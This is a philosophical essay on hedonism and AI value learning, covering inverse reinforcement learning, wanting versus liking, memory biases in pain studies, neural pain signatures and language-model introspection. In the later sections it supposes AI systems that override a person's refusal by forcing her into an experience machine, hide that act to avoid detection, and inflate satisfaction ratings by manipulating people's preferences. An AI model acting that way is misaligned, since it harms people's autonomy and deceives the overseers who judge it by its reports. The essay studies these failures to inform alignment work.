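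Niikawa considers the objection that most people don't find consciousness sublime. If a man finds beauty in chewing gum stuck to the street, he should distrust his reaction, because most people would call the gum ugly. But Niikawa thinks that most people, if asked about consciousness, would just be perplexed. To feel awe, they would have to understand why consciousness is mysterious and attend to it in the right way, much as they might have to study contemporary art to appreciate it. Hewitt likewise thinks that recognizing the goodness in pleasure takes careful work. If she may discount people who haven't looked carefully enough, Niikawa may do the same.

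Niikawa thinks that the sublimity of consciousness would explain why it is wrong to kill a conscious being who can't feel anything pleasant or unpleasant. David Chalmers calls such beings Vulcans. They may still think, perceive and have moral goals. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill them to give small benefits to creatures that can feel pleasure or pain.

In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) explains the wrong differently. He describes Artemis, perhaps an alien or a robot, who guides her actions by rational reflection but has no emotions, moods, pleasures or pains. He argues that nothing can be good or bad for her, since what is good for someone must stir some feeling in them. But he thinks others can still wrong her, because she is autonomous, meaning that she governs her own life. People owe one another a kind of respect that is distinct from concern for their welfare.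 For example, it is wrong to slip meat into a vegan housemate's stew even if the protein would be good for her. Mogensen sees no reason to limit this respect to those who can be better or worse off.

He doesn't think consciousness by itself explains why killing Vulcans is wrong. An animal fixed to the seabed might experience only a low, unvarying hum, and it would have little or no claim on anyone. His own explanation is harder to compare with hedonism than Niikawa's, because it concerns whom people can wrong, not which things are good. Someone could believe that pleasure is the only good and also that autonomous beings have rights. Sinhababu rules out this combination by defining ethical hedonism as the view that pleasure's goodness and whatever it entails are the only moral facts.

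Mogensen relies on intuitions about cases, and he sets aside theories on which only welfare matters. A hedonist can reject those intuitions without circularity if the argument from disagreement succeeds. But the hedonist can't treat the lack of pleasure in Artemis's life as evidence that she doesn't matter, since the dispute is about whether someone can matter without pleasure.

Mogensen asks whether it would be permissible to kill any number of beings like Artemis to give a hamster a juicy huckleberry. A utilitarian hedonist who denies that autonomy matters has to say that killing them would be right if nobody else would lose any pleasure as a result. One who only doubts that autonomy matters can spare them, as long as he thinks killing them is more likely to be wrong in itself than sparing them is.

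## How much can behavior and reports reveal about what someone feels?

If a hedonist has to choose between Ann's pleasure and Ben's, he needs to know how much pleasure each is having. He can't introspect on their feelings, so he has to estimate them from what Ann and Ben do, what they say and how their bodies respond. A value learner is in the same position. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), much of the AI safety literature treats people's preferences as something a system should infer from their behavior or feedback and then satisfy. A hedonist would treat those preferences mainly as evidence of what people feel.

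### Working backward from choices

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes what someone does and looks for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, and the program usually assumes that people tend to choose whatever brings them more reward. Suppose a woman takes either a warm bath or a cold shower every evening. On a common version of the assumption, the probability of each choice is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its reward *R*:

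P(bath) = *e*^R(bath) / (*e*^R(bath) + *e*^R(shower))

If she takes the bath on 73 evenings out of 100, the bath's reward must be about 1 higher than the shower's. Her choices reveal only the difference, since adding 5 to both rewards would leave the probabilities unchanged.

The calculation depends on the assumption about how she chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without it. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which is whatever turns her rewards into choices, including all her mistakes and biases. The observer sees only the choices. If the woman always takes the bath, at least three descriptions fit:

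| How she chooses | Reward for bath | Reward for shower | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the higher reward | 1 | −1 | Takes the bath |
| Picks the lower reward | −1 | 1 | Takes the bath |
| Takes the bath whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Takes the bath |

On the second description, she hates baths and reliably picks what she hates. A household robot that accepted this description might cut off her hot water. Any choices can be described this way, because for any planner *p* there is an opposite planner −*p* that treats every reward function *R* as *p* would treat −*R*. So −*p* with the rewards −*R* makes the same choices as *p* with *R*.

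Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer won't help. Preferring the simplest explanation won't help either, because a program for the second description needs only a couple more minus signs than a program for the first. They also argue that the right description of a real person is more complicated than some absurd ones, because it has to include the strength of each of her biases. This last claim is a conjecture, and a program's length depends partly on the programming language, but the problem of opposite rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture.

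Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people can dismiss the second description only because they already share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann think a program needs some of these assumptions too, because it can't get them from observed behavior alone.

The assumption that people don't systematically choose what they hate is easy to grant, but others are harder to settle. For example, a man might smoke twenty cigarettes a day and say he wishes he could stop. He may enjoy smoking and say this only to please his wife, or he may hardly enjoy it and be unable to control himself. Both accounts fit his choices, and neither is absurd.

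Even the correct reward function would describe what someone pursues, which needn't be pleasure. Phoebe refused to enter the experience machine, though she would have had more pleasure inside. A learner that inferred her reward function correctly would therefore assign a high reward to staying out. To predict how she would feel, it would have to disregard her refusal.

*Constructive Alignment* raises a further problem: a system that succeeds whenever it satisfies people's preferences can also succeed by changing them. Someone who values autonomy will object to this in itself. A hedonist will object only if people get less enjoyment from their new preferences than from their old ones, but a system that tracks only preferences wouldn't detect the loss.

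### Wanting without liking

Smokers who hardly enjoy their cigarettes may be common. In 1993, Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed that the brain's mesolimbic dopamine system makes people want drugs and other rewards but doesn't produce the pleasure of having them. They argued that in some people, drug use makes this system more sensitive for a long time, so these people want the drug more without liking it more. Robinson and Berridge (2024) review the theory in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. If the theory is right, a learner that measures pleasure by how hard people pursue something will overestimate an addict's pleasure, and the error will grow as the addiction gets worse.

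*Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) separates wanting, liking and learning. Berridge and his colleagues measure a rat's liking by watching its mouth. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste sugar, and gape when they taste something disgusting.

Rats can want something they have never liked. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Mike Robinson and Berridge, 2013) reports an experiment that shows this. Rats learned that whenever a certain metal lever appeared, a solution about three times as salty as seawater would flow into their mouths. They came to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. The experimenters then injected them with drugs that made their bodies respond as if they were badly short of salt, which had never happened to them before. When the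 lever appeared the next day, without any salt, the rats rushed to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day.

An observer who inferred from this that the rats had enjoyed the salt would have been wrong. But their wanting did predict that they would like it the next time. When they tasted the solution again later that day, they showed about forty times as many signs of liking as before, so the experiment doesn't show that they wanted something they wouldn't like.

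*The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain* (Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge, 2020) comes closer to separating wanting from liking completely. The researchers used light to stimulate neurons in the central amygdala, a small region deep in the brain, whenever a rat encountered a particular object. Rats that got the stimulation with sugar pursued only sugar, and rats that got it with cocaine pursued only cocaine. When the object was a rod that gave painful shocks, the rats kept going back and shocking themselves. An experiment reported in *Wanting what hurts* produced this attraction by stimulating one type of neuron in the same region.

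A skeptic could suggest that the rats enjoyed the stimulation enough to put up with the shocks, or that it made the shocks feel good. To answer this, the experimenters need a measure of liking that doesn't depend on what the rats pursue. Mouth movements are such a measure, but they are behavior too. Treating them as better evidence of pleasure than lever presses requires what Armstrong and Mindermann would call a normative assumption. The assumption is reasonable because rats make these movements in response to tastes and not to get anything.

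Philosophers such as Heathwood, who think that pleasure consists in wanting an experience while having it, can accept that an addict may crave a drug all morning without wanting the resulting experience very much when it comes. But an observer usually sees the craving and has to guess how much the addict wants the experience during it. Hewitt's example of a patient who smiled at brain stimulation she wasn't enjoying shows that behavior during an experience can also be misleading.

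### Choosing the longer pain

People can also choose the worse of two experiences because they remember it as better. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students put their hands in cold water in two trials, with the order varied between students. In the short trial, a student kept one hand in water at 14.1°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with his other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to 15.2°C. Most students found the warmer water less painful but still unpleasant.

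During both trials, the students turned a dial to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds, the average was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one, so the two had felt about equally bad up to that point. In the last 30 seconds of the long trial, the average fell by 2.65. The experimenters then asked each student which trial he would rather repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the long one.

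The better ending seems to explain their choice. Of the 21 students whose discomfort had fallen by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial, compared with five of the other 11. When the experimenters repeated the study without the dial, 24 of 37 participants chose the long trial.

Invented ratings make the problem for a value learner easier to see. Suppose a student's discomfort is 8 for the first 60 seconds and 6 for the last 30, and that each point of discomfort lasting one second counts as one unit of pain:

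- Short trial: 60 × 8 = 480 units
- Long trial: (60 × 8) + (30 × 6) = 660 units

A learner that assumes people tend to choose what is less painful will rank the 660 units above the 480. By the formula from the bath example, 22 choices against 10 mean that the long trial's reward is about 0.79 higher. If thousands more students chose in the same proportions, the learner would only become more confident in this answer.

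With a different planner, the learner could reach the opposite conclusion. Kahneman and his colleagues found that people judge a past episode largely by averaging its worst moment and its last. By this rule, the short trial scores (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 and the long one (8 + 6) / 2 = 7, so the long one seems milder. A learner given this rule could keep the totals of 480 and 660 and treat the students' choice as a mistake. But the choices don't show that it was a mistake, since someone could argue that how an experience ends matters more than how long it lasts and that the students chose well.

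Kahneman and colleagues think choosing the long trial was a mistake. None of the students mentioned any advantage of it that would make up for the extra pain, and the experimenters doubt that anyone would have kept his hand in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. One student muttered that his choice didn't seem to make much sense. According to Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), the claim that adding moments of misery makes an experience worse has the force of a logical principle. It is hard to disagree, but this is a claim about value that the learner would have to be given.

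The exact totals rest on a stronger assumption, that one point on the scale represents the same amount of discomfort at 8 as at 6. Ranking the two trials by how bad they were doesn't require this. The long trial contained everything in the short one, so it was worse as long as the last 30 seconds were unpleasant overall.

A system that imitated the students would repeat their mistake. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (2025) raises a similar objection to aligning AI systems with observed human behavior, because the systems would take on human biases. It suggests prescribed standards as one alternative. Fredrickson and Kahneman's principle could be such a standard, but someone has to decide which standards to prescribe.

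Doctors face a practical version of the problem. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asked whether they should prolong a painful procedure if the patient will then remember it as less bad. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, thinks that Kahneman's results pose no serious ethical dilemma. A hedonist can say that the extra 180 units of displeasure count against prolonging the procedure, but that a patient who remembers it as less bad may dread the next one less. On this view, the doctor should prolong the procedure if doing so spares her more than 180 units later. To work this out, the doctor would have to know how she felt at each stage, which he could not learn from her choices or memories.

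### What someone's seven means

Researchers can also ask people how they feel, but the answers can depend on when they ask. In the cold-water study, most students said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, although on average they knew that it had lasted longer. Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found a similar pattern in patients who rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy. How bad patients later said the procedure had been depended on its worst and final moments, but not significantly on its length, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes. The doctors and nurses judged the procedures without seeing the patients' ratings, and their judgments followed the same pattern, so asking witnesses wouldn't have corrected the patients' memories.

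Ratings made at the time avoid this problem, but they still depend on noticing what one feels. The man in Haybron's example would not have reported that his refrigerator bothered him until it stopped.

Comparing ratings between people is harder. As the Happier Lives Institute explains in *The comparability of subjective scales*, someone who rates her happiness from 0 to 10 must turn the intensity of her feeling into a number. We can add up different people's ratings only if each point on the scale stands for the same change in intensity, and each number stands for the same intensity for everyone.

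Suppose a treatment raises Ann's rating of how she feels from 4 to 6 and Ben's from 5 to 8. Ben's rating rises more, but if one of his points represents half as much feeling as one of hers, he has gained only 1.5 of her points, and she has gained 2. His ratings might even be merely ordinal, meaning that a higher number shows he feels better but not how much better. Then we couldn't tell whether going from 5 to 6 was as big an improvement for him as going from 7 to 8.

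*A Happy Probability* (2024) recommends asking how close the steps on a rating scale are to equal, rather than whether they are exactly equal. This seems right, because a ruler with slightly uneven marks can still show that a table is longer than a matchbox. Similarly, if Ben's rating rose by ten times as many points as Ann's, he would have gained more even if each of his points represented half as much feeling as hers. But many decisions involve smaller differences, where unequal points could change who gained more.

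Some evidence suggests that people use these scales consistently. Kaiser and Oswald's *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (2022) analyzed about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people for many years: 34 in Germany, 25 in the UK and 20 in Australia (Oxford Sparks, *Feelings 'ratings' are highly predictive of future behaviour*). People who gave lower ratings were more likely to later leave their jobs, partners or neighborhoods, or to go to the hospital. Those who rated their job satisfaction 6 out of 7 had only a 10% chance of quitting, according to Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive*.

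In all three countries, each step down the scale went with roughly the same increase in the chance of leaving. Kaiser and Oswald conclude that people can successfully use a numerical scale for feelings, although nobody knows how they do it. Kaiser has said the results may not hold in poorer countries.

The straight line between ratings and quitting doesn't prove that each step on the scale is an equal amount of feeling. Suppose three workers' true dissatisfaction is 1, 4 and 9, they report it as 1, 2 and 3, and their chances of quitting are 5%, 10% and 15%. Their chances rise evenly with their reports but not with their feelings, because reports and chances are both proportional to the square root of the feeling. Kaiser and Oswald's results make it unlikely that ratings are arbitrary, but they don't rule out this kind of distortion. They also concern averages, so they can't show that Ann's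 7 means the same as Ben's. And someone who rates her job may be judging her pay and prospects as well as how she feels at work.

People can rate the same painful stimulus very differently. In *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined data from 399 people who each received ten laser pulses of the same energy. On a scale from 0 to 10, one person's average rating was 0.8 and another's was 9.9. The pulses may have hurt some people far more than others, or people may have used the scale differently. We can't tell from the ratings alone how much each contributed to the difference.

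### A brain signature of pain

A measure of pain that didn't depend on what people said might help. Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, developed one in four studies with 114 healthy participants. They first applied heat to the forearms of 20 people in a brain scanner and asked how much it hurt. A program then weighted the activity at many points in the brain so that the weighted sum predicted the ratings as closely as possible. The pattern of weights is the signature, and anyone's brain scan can be scored with it. When the researchers tested each person using weights derived from the others, the predictions were off by about one point on average on a 9-point scale.

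A second study tested the signature on 33 new people. The signature classified 93% of the painful conditions as painful and 93% of the merely warm ones as painless. In a third study, 40 people who had recently been through a painful breakup looked at photographs of their former partners. The signature again distinguished physical pain from what they felt when looking at the photographs, but less accurately. It identified 85% of the painful heat conditions but also classified 27% of the photograph conditions as painful. In a fourth study, the opioid remifentanil substantially reduced the signature's response to heat.

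The signature did best when the researchers compared two scans from one person and picked the one with the higher score. This identified the more painful condition for all 33 people in the second study, and separated heat from the photographs for 95% of those in the third. As Wager and colleagues point out, such comparisons don't require people to use the rating scale in the same way. But because each comparison involves only one person, it doesn't help a hedonist compare Ann's pain with Ben's.

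It is also unclear which part of pain the signature measures. Intense warmth scored higher than mild warmth in every case, though neither was painful. *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* (2015) observes that the score follows how much pain people report more closely than the heat itself. But it adds that the earlier studies didn't separate a pain's intensity from its unpleasantness, since the two usually rise and fall together. An exception is people on morphine who still feel pain but don't mind it. Hedonists care only about the unpleasantness, so they would need to know how such people score.

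Later studies have found both better and worse results. *Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception* (2017) combined the signature with a second one. The two explained about 26% of the variation in ratings of single stimuli, but 89% when the researchers averaged over groups of 25 trials with similar ratings. Averaging removes much of the noise in brain scans. A system could average many scans to estimate how painful a type of treatment usually is, but it would be much less accurate about how a particular patient feels at a particular moment.

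*The neurologic pain signature responds to nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory treatment vs placebo* (2022) tested patients with knee arthritis. Naproxen, a common painkiller, mildly to moderately reduced their brain measures' response to pain, but a placebo didn't. Patients often report less pain after a placebo. If those reports are right, the signature missed a real improvement, but if the placebo only makes patients say they feel better, the signature was more accurate than the reports. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how the patients actually felt. However, Zhang and his colleagues found that in one of their datasets, the same signature did predict how much relief different people reported from a placebo.

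Zhang's team also built a new model to predict how much the same stimulus hurts different people. They used six sets of scans from 1,046 people in China, the United States and South Korea. The model explained a little over 20% of the differences between people's ratings in a group it hadn't been trained on, and about 36% when combined with questionnaires and behavioral tests. It predicted ratings of pain from lasers, pressure and contact heat. The 2013 signature failed in some of the datasets, especially one that included older people and patients with chronic pain.

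Measures of most unpleasant feelings are less developed than measures of pain from a burn on the forearm. *Affective neural signatures do not distinguish women with emotion dysregulation* reports that neural signatures of negative emotion had an internal consistency between 0.48 and 0.72, where 1 is perfect. *Functional magnetic resonance imaging in neuropathic pain* (2026), a review of research on pain from nerve damage, describes the move from brain scans to clinical tools as just beginning. Only 3.1% of the articles it surveyed mentioned machine learning.

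Even a more accurate signature would reproduce any error that people's ratings have in common, because the program that creates it is trained to predict those ratings. Suppose everyone in the training group has a burn and a dull ache, which together are as bad as an 8, but they overlook the ache and rate their pain a 6. The program will learn to predict 6 from their brain activity. When researchers test the signature on new people who also overlook their aches, it will seem accurate.

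A signature can correct errors that only a few people make. If a stoical man says 3 when his brain activity resembles that of people who say 8, he may be in more pain than he admits. Or he may feel less than they do, for a reason the signature doesn't capture. The same uncertainty applies to the nearly 80% of the differences between people that Zhang's brain model leaves unexplained. Some of these differences are noise, some may be due to how people use the scale, and some may be real differences in feeling. To separate these, researchers would need a measure of pain that they hadn't checked against ratings.

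### Combining the evidence

Each source of evidence can help correct some of the mistakes in the others. If an addict keeps taking a drug but gives it low ratings while he is on it, we have reason to think he enjoys it less than his behavior suggests. Ratings that patients give during a procedure can correct what they say about it afterward. Brain scans can provide evidence about people who can't describe their pain, such as babies, though a pattern of brain activity that indicates pain in adults might not do so in babies.

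A learner can't just accept whatever most of its evidence supports. In the cold-water study, the students' choices and memories both favored the long trial, and only the dial ratings counted against it. Going by the majority would have given the wrong answer. The choices and memories weren't independent, because the students almost always chose the trial they remembered as easier. So a learner also needs to know which of its sources are likely to go wrong together, and it can't learn this just by counting how often they agree.

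A system that acts on what it measures can also make its measurements less accurate. A system meant to raise Ben's happiness rating from 5 to 7 might improve his life, or it might persuade him that what he used to call a 5 is really a 7. Using several measures makes the second case easier to detect, because Ben's rating would rise while the other measures mostly stayed the same.

Agreement between reports and behavior shows only that both reflect something in common. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compares what language models say they prefer with what they choose as they move around a virtual environment. It treats preferences as evidence of welfare because, on many theories, satisfied preferences and welfare go together. If a model consistently chose what it said it preferred, that would be evidence of stable preferences, but it wouldn't show that the model felt anything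 or that getting what it preferred would be pleasant.

In people, a feeling is a much more plausible common cause of words and behavior, but no combination of reports, behavior and brain scans can reveal its absolute size. Suppose that Ben feels everything twice as intensely as Ann, but that it takes twice as much feeling to make him cry out, give a rating of 7, or pay for a painkiller. Their words and behavior would then be exactly alike. Their brain scans might be alike too, if the same brain activity produced twice as much feeling in him. As with reward in the example of the woman and her bath, an observer can explain the same evidence by assuming that Ben's feelings are stronger but have weaker effects.

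This is unlikely if we assume that people with similar brains in similar conditions have similar feelings. Sinhababu relies on much the same assumption when he argues that other people's pleasure is good. A learner could adopt it whether or not it could know that the state it was estimating was good. But the learner would have to decide how similar two brains need to be, and pain is hardest to compare between people whose brains respond differently to the same laser pulse.

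## Can a learner that feels nothing know that pleasure is good?

Suppose a value learner can predict, as well as anyone could, how much Ann will enjoy an afternoon with the nurse and how much Ben will mind missing it, but feels nothing itself. It also stores the sentence "pleasure is good" and plans accordingly. Philosophers disagree about whether a program can have beliefs, but we can still ask whether the learner has any good basis for the sentence. Sinhababu and Hewitt built their theories for people, so we mostly have to infer what those theories imply about such a machine.

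### Taking people's word for it

The learner can't introspect on pleasure, but people can tell it what they find when they do. According to Sinhababu, trusting them works only if what they say is true, but this condition doesn't require the listener to have feelings. If the cook learns by introspection that her pain is bad and says so, the learner can come to know it from her. If her introspection is right 95% of the time and, independently, she reports it correctly 95% of the time, both steps will succeed about 90% of the time.

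But the learner hears from millions of people, and most of what they say about value doesn't come from introspection. Suppose it collects 1,000 statements about value. Introspection produced 20 of them, of which 19 are true. Other processes produced the remaining 980, of which 392 are true. If the learner believes every statement, it will be right about 411 of them, or roughly 41%. To match the 95% accuracy of introspection, it has to identify the 20 statements that introspection produced.

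Sorting the statements by subject would help. On Sinhababu's view, introspection gives no knowledge about actions or character, so the learner could ignore claims that stealing is wrong or that courage is a virtue. But some statements about the value of experiences don't come from introspection. A man whose church taught him to feel guilty about sex might write that the pleasure was bad, and his sentence would look just like an introspective report. If the learner discarded every statement that condemns a pleasure, on the ground that introspection never shows pleasure to be bad, it would be assuming what it was supposed to learn from people.

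The learner could instead look for signs of guilt, such as whether the man changed his mind after leaving his church. With enough data, a machine might do this better than psychologists. Praise is harder to classify. Someone who says "That felt good, and it was good" might be reporting what she found by introspection, or she might only be expressing her liking for the experience. When Sinhababu has doubts, he can taste something pleasant and consider the experience again, which the learner can't do.

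The learner also can't solve the problem by trusting one careful author. Sinhababu assesses broad processes such as eyesight and wishful thinking, and says that trusting a particular person or text is too narrow to count as one. His own standard is that people should keep beliefs that come from reliable processes, but he allows philosophers who find this too lenient to require that people also have reason to think the processes are reliable. A learner that happened to read only introspective reports would meet the first standard by luck. To meet the second, it would need evidence that introspection is reliable. It could get some by comparing what people say about loudness with the tones they heard, but it would still need a philosophical argument that introspection is also reliable about goodness.

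The learner also might not fully understand what it had been told. Sinhababu thinks that fully understanding yellow requires knowing what it is like to see it. If people had no feelings such as hope and guilt, he says, goodness would be as hard for them to understand as yellow is for someone who has never experienced it. The learner could still know that pleasure is good, just as a man can know from his doctor that his cholesterol is high while having only a vague idea of what cholesterol is. But the man will be bad at working out what follows from having high cholesterol, and the learner may have similar trouble applying the idea of goodness to cases that nobody has described.

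### Tracking a feeling without having it

Hewitt's theory makes the gap in the learner's understanding more serious, because on her view people get the idea of goodness from a felt quality that nobody could convey to someone who had never felt it. Hewitt assumes her readers have felt it and describes situations in which it usually occurs, hoping they will recognize what she means.

The learner can use those descriptions too, though not to recognize anything. Similarly, a piano technician deaf from birth could tune the A above middle C to 440 vibrations a second with an electronic meter, and know which combinations of notes other people find harsh. She might tune a piano better than many people who can hear it. The learner could tell which states are good on Hewitt's theory, and which are better than others, without having the idea of goodness that people have. It would use "good" to mean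 something like "having the quality that people notice in these situations".

The technician has one advantage over the learner. Her meter could detect a faint hum that everyone overlooked, because a hum is a vibration in the air. The learner's estimates of feelings depend on people's reports, so it would probably miss an ache that everyone overlooked. But human observers also have to infer what others feel. The cook's memory of her own burn may help her imagine a stranger's, but she won't learn much from it about what an octopus feels.

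Hewitt doubts that people could function normally without these feelings, and she acknowledges that this doubt assumes feelings affect behavior. A machine that made ordinary decisions well without feeling anything would show that not every competent decision-maker needs feelings. It wouldn't refute Hewitt, though, because human brains might use feelings to do what the machine does in some other way.

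On Carlsmith's view, the learner's lack of feelings matters less for its knowledge of value. If goodness is pleasantness by definition, Carlsmith says, finding out what is good means finding out what is pleasant, and the learner is very good at that. If "good" refers to whatever property regulates people's use of the word, a large collection of human writing is more useful for identifying that property than the experience of a hot bath. And if goodness lies beyond the natural world, Wendell doesn't gain access to it by attending to his bath, so he is no better off than the learner. In each case, the learner lacks acquaintance with a natural fact, what pleasure is like. That may be a real gap in its knowledge, but Carlsmith thinks such acquaintance provides no special route to knowledge of value.

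### Feeling pain for the first time

In *Feeling pain for the very first time*, Kahane (2009) gives a reason to think that the gap does concern value. He argues that someone who feels pain for the first time gains new normative knowledge, meaning knowledge about what people have reason to do or what is good or bad. He uses this to argue against internalism about practical reason, the view that a person's reasons depend on her own desires and motives. He thinks the case is also a problem for constructivists and others who base value on people's attitudes.

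Kahane modeled his argument on Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows all the physical facts about color vision, but she seems to learn something when she leaves and sees a ripe tomato. In *What Mary Didn't Know*, Jackson (1986) points out that people who think all facts are physical can easily accept that she learns about her own new experience, because there were no facts about it to know before she saw red. Their difficulty is that she also seems to learn what other people's experiences had been like all along.

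Suppose, similarly, that Nora has never felt pain, but she knows what happens in people's nerves when they burn themselves and how badly they want the pain to stop. If their reasons depend only on their desires, Nora seems to know enough to work out what reasons they have. Then she burns her own hand and thinks, "So that's why it matters." If she has learned something new about the reasons other people had, those reasons can't depend only on the desires she already knew about.

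If this argument works, the learner is like Nora before the burn, and more data about desires won't give it what she gained. But people could have told Nora that pain is bad before she was burned, just as Mary could have known from books that tomatoes are red. So Nora must have learned something else from the burn, such as how bad pain is or what makes it bad.

An internalist can reply that Nora has learned why people avoid pain, not why they ought to. Knowing what it is like to have a feeling she desperately wants to end helps her understand why the cook ran to the tap. She also has a new reason to look after her hand, because she has a new aversion. Neither her new understanding nor her new reason requires value to be independent of desire. The thought "I had no idea how bad it was" doesn't settle the matter, because it might be about how awful the pain felt or about how important it is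 to prevent such pain. Carlsmith's nihilist would accept only the first reading.

In *Metaethical Experientialism*, Lee claims that anyone who knows what extreme pain feels like is in a position to know that it is bad. He thinks an ethical conclusion here follows from purely descriptive premises. Even if he is right, this leaves open whether a learner that has never felt pain can know that pain is bad. Similarly, anyone who sees rain falling is in a position to know that it is raining, but someone who can't see outside can find out by asking.

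### Three learners and one refusal

A learner's actions depend partly on what its designers built it to estimate. For example, three systems could have the same records of people's choices, moral opinions, ratings and brain scans but estimate different things. A choice learner estimates what each person would choose, a judgment learner estimates what most people would approve of, and a pleasure learner estimates how much pleasure and displeasure there will be. Each then does whatever scores highest by its own measure.

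Suppose all three can put people into experience machines. Phoebe will have 100 more units of pleasure than of displeasure if she stays out, and 120 more if she goes in, but she refuses. Her neighbor Leo would gain the same amount and asks to go in. Most people think it would be wrong to put Phoebe in against her will, and most also think it would be wrong to let Leo waste his life in a tank. If nobody else's feelings are affected, the learners will act as follows:

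| Learner | Phoebe, who refuses | Leo, who asks to go in |
|---|---|---|
| Choice learner | Leaves her out | Puts him in |
| Judgment learner | Leaves her out | Keeps him out |
| Pleasure learner | Puts her in | Puts him in |

If hedonism is true, the choice learner wastes 20 units by leaving Phoebe out. It chooses correctly for Leo, but only because he happens to want what will please him. If he had asked for a machine that made him miserable, it would have granted that request too. The judgment learner wastes 40 units, 20 for each person. It also inherits the moral opinions of whoever supplied its data, so if it had learned from Homer's audience, it might have classified hanging the servant women as acceptable.

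The pleasure learner makes neither of these mistakes about Phoebe and Leo, but many hedonists would still object to what it does to Phoebe. As Carlsmith expects, they would say that acts like this usually have bad effects, and that Wendell's horror is a response to those effects. If the news spread and 10,000 people each lost 0.01 units through fear of being next, the total loss would be 100 units, five times what Phoebe gained, and the pleasure learner would leave her alone. But it could avoid that loss by keeping the kidnapping secret, as Allan did by leaving an android in her place, so Phoebe's protection would depend on how likely the learner was to get caught.

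If hedonism is false and Phoebe's refusal matters in itself, the pleasure learner may do her a serious wrong. Yet Phoebe would report that she was happy, her brain scans would support her report, and her score would be 120, as the learner had predicted. Designers who judged the learner only by how well it predicted feelings would have no reason to change it. Better measurements of pleasure wouldn't fix this, because the learner's mistake would be to treat pleasure as the only thing that matters.

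The designers could build in some doubt, like the family's doubt about selling their father's piano. If the learner gave a 10% chance to overriding a refusal being bad in itself, and as bad as losing 500 units, the expected loss of 50 units would outweigh the 20 that Phoebe would gain. But the pleasure learner couldn't get either the 10% or the 500 from data about feelings. It would have to get them from its designers or from people's moral judgments, which Sinhababu thinks are unreliable.

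### When a language model says that pleasure is good

A language model learns to predict text, much of it written by people who think that pleasure is good and pain is bad. If someone asks the model about the value of pleasure, its answer will probably be that pleasure is good. The answer might even include a claim to have found this by introspection, since people have written that too.

A model's statement that pleasure is good is weak evidence that it has introspected on anything. Suppose we initially think there is a 10% chance that the model can introspect on pleasures of its own. If it would say that pleasure is good 99% of the time whether or not it could, hearing it say so should leave our estimate at 10%. Now suppose the model had never read anything about the value of experience, and would say that pleasure is good 50% of the time if it could introspect on pleasure but only 5% of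 the time if it couldn't. Hearing it say so should then raise our estimate from 10% to about 53%.

Training a model of that second kind would be difficult. Removing philosophy books from its training data wouldn't be enough, because words like "awful" and "lovely" express both how something feels and what people think of it. A model could learn from restaurant reviews that people speak well of whatever feels good. If the model denied having feelings, that would be weak evidence that it had none, since developers can train a model to deny having feelings as easily as to claim them.

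The model's answer also adds little to the evidence that pleasure is good. If a million people have written that it is and the model repeats them, we still have only a million witnesses. The model may be a useful guide to what people think, but repeating their testimony doesn't make it more reliable.

Experiments that change a model's internal states could provide better evidence than its answers alone. For example, researchers might find a pattern of activity that appears when a model processes frightening stories, strengthen that pattern while the model reads a recipe, and ask whether it notices anything unusual. The model would have to identify the change before it showed in the model's own writing, since otherwise it might be inferring the change from the text, as any reader could. The researchers would also have to ask the same question many times without changing anything, to see how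 often the model wrongly reported a change.

A model that passed this test would have some access to its own internal states. But phenomenal introspection requires an experience to attend to, and a system could report its internal states accurately without experiencing anything, as a car does when it signals that its oil is low. The fear-related pattern might make the model write more nervously, and so have some of the effects that fear has in people, but a novelist can write a terrified character's thoughts without being terrified. The test wouldn't show whether the model was afraid or only good at representing fear.

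### If the learner has feelings

If the learner does feel pleasure, it doesn't have to rely on testimony, because by Sinhababu's argument it can learn that its pleasure is good by attending to it. Sinhababu says it may be hard to tell whether beings very unlike humans can feel pleasure, but that if they can, their pleasure is good.

The learner would still have to work out whether human pleasure was like its own. Sinhababu's inference from his own pleasure to other people's relies on the two being alike. A machine whose pleasure resembled ours only in making it continue what it was doing would have a weaker basis for this inference. Its training might also mislead it about its own feelings. Carlsmith, crediting David Chalmers, mentions that a person who expects to be burned may briefly mistake a cold sensation for a hot one. A machine that had read a lot about joy might make a similar mistake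 about what it felt.

A conscious machine's reports could also help test the theory that direct contact with a non-natural goodness explains what people say about pleasure. Carlsmith says this theory should also predict the moral views of aliens and superintelligent AI systems. One natural prediction is that a conscious machine would call its pleasure good even if it had never learned any human opinions about value. If it didn't, that would count against the theory. But if it did, the view that value depends on attitudes could explain that too, since the machine would presumably like its pleasures.

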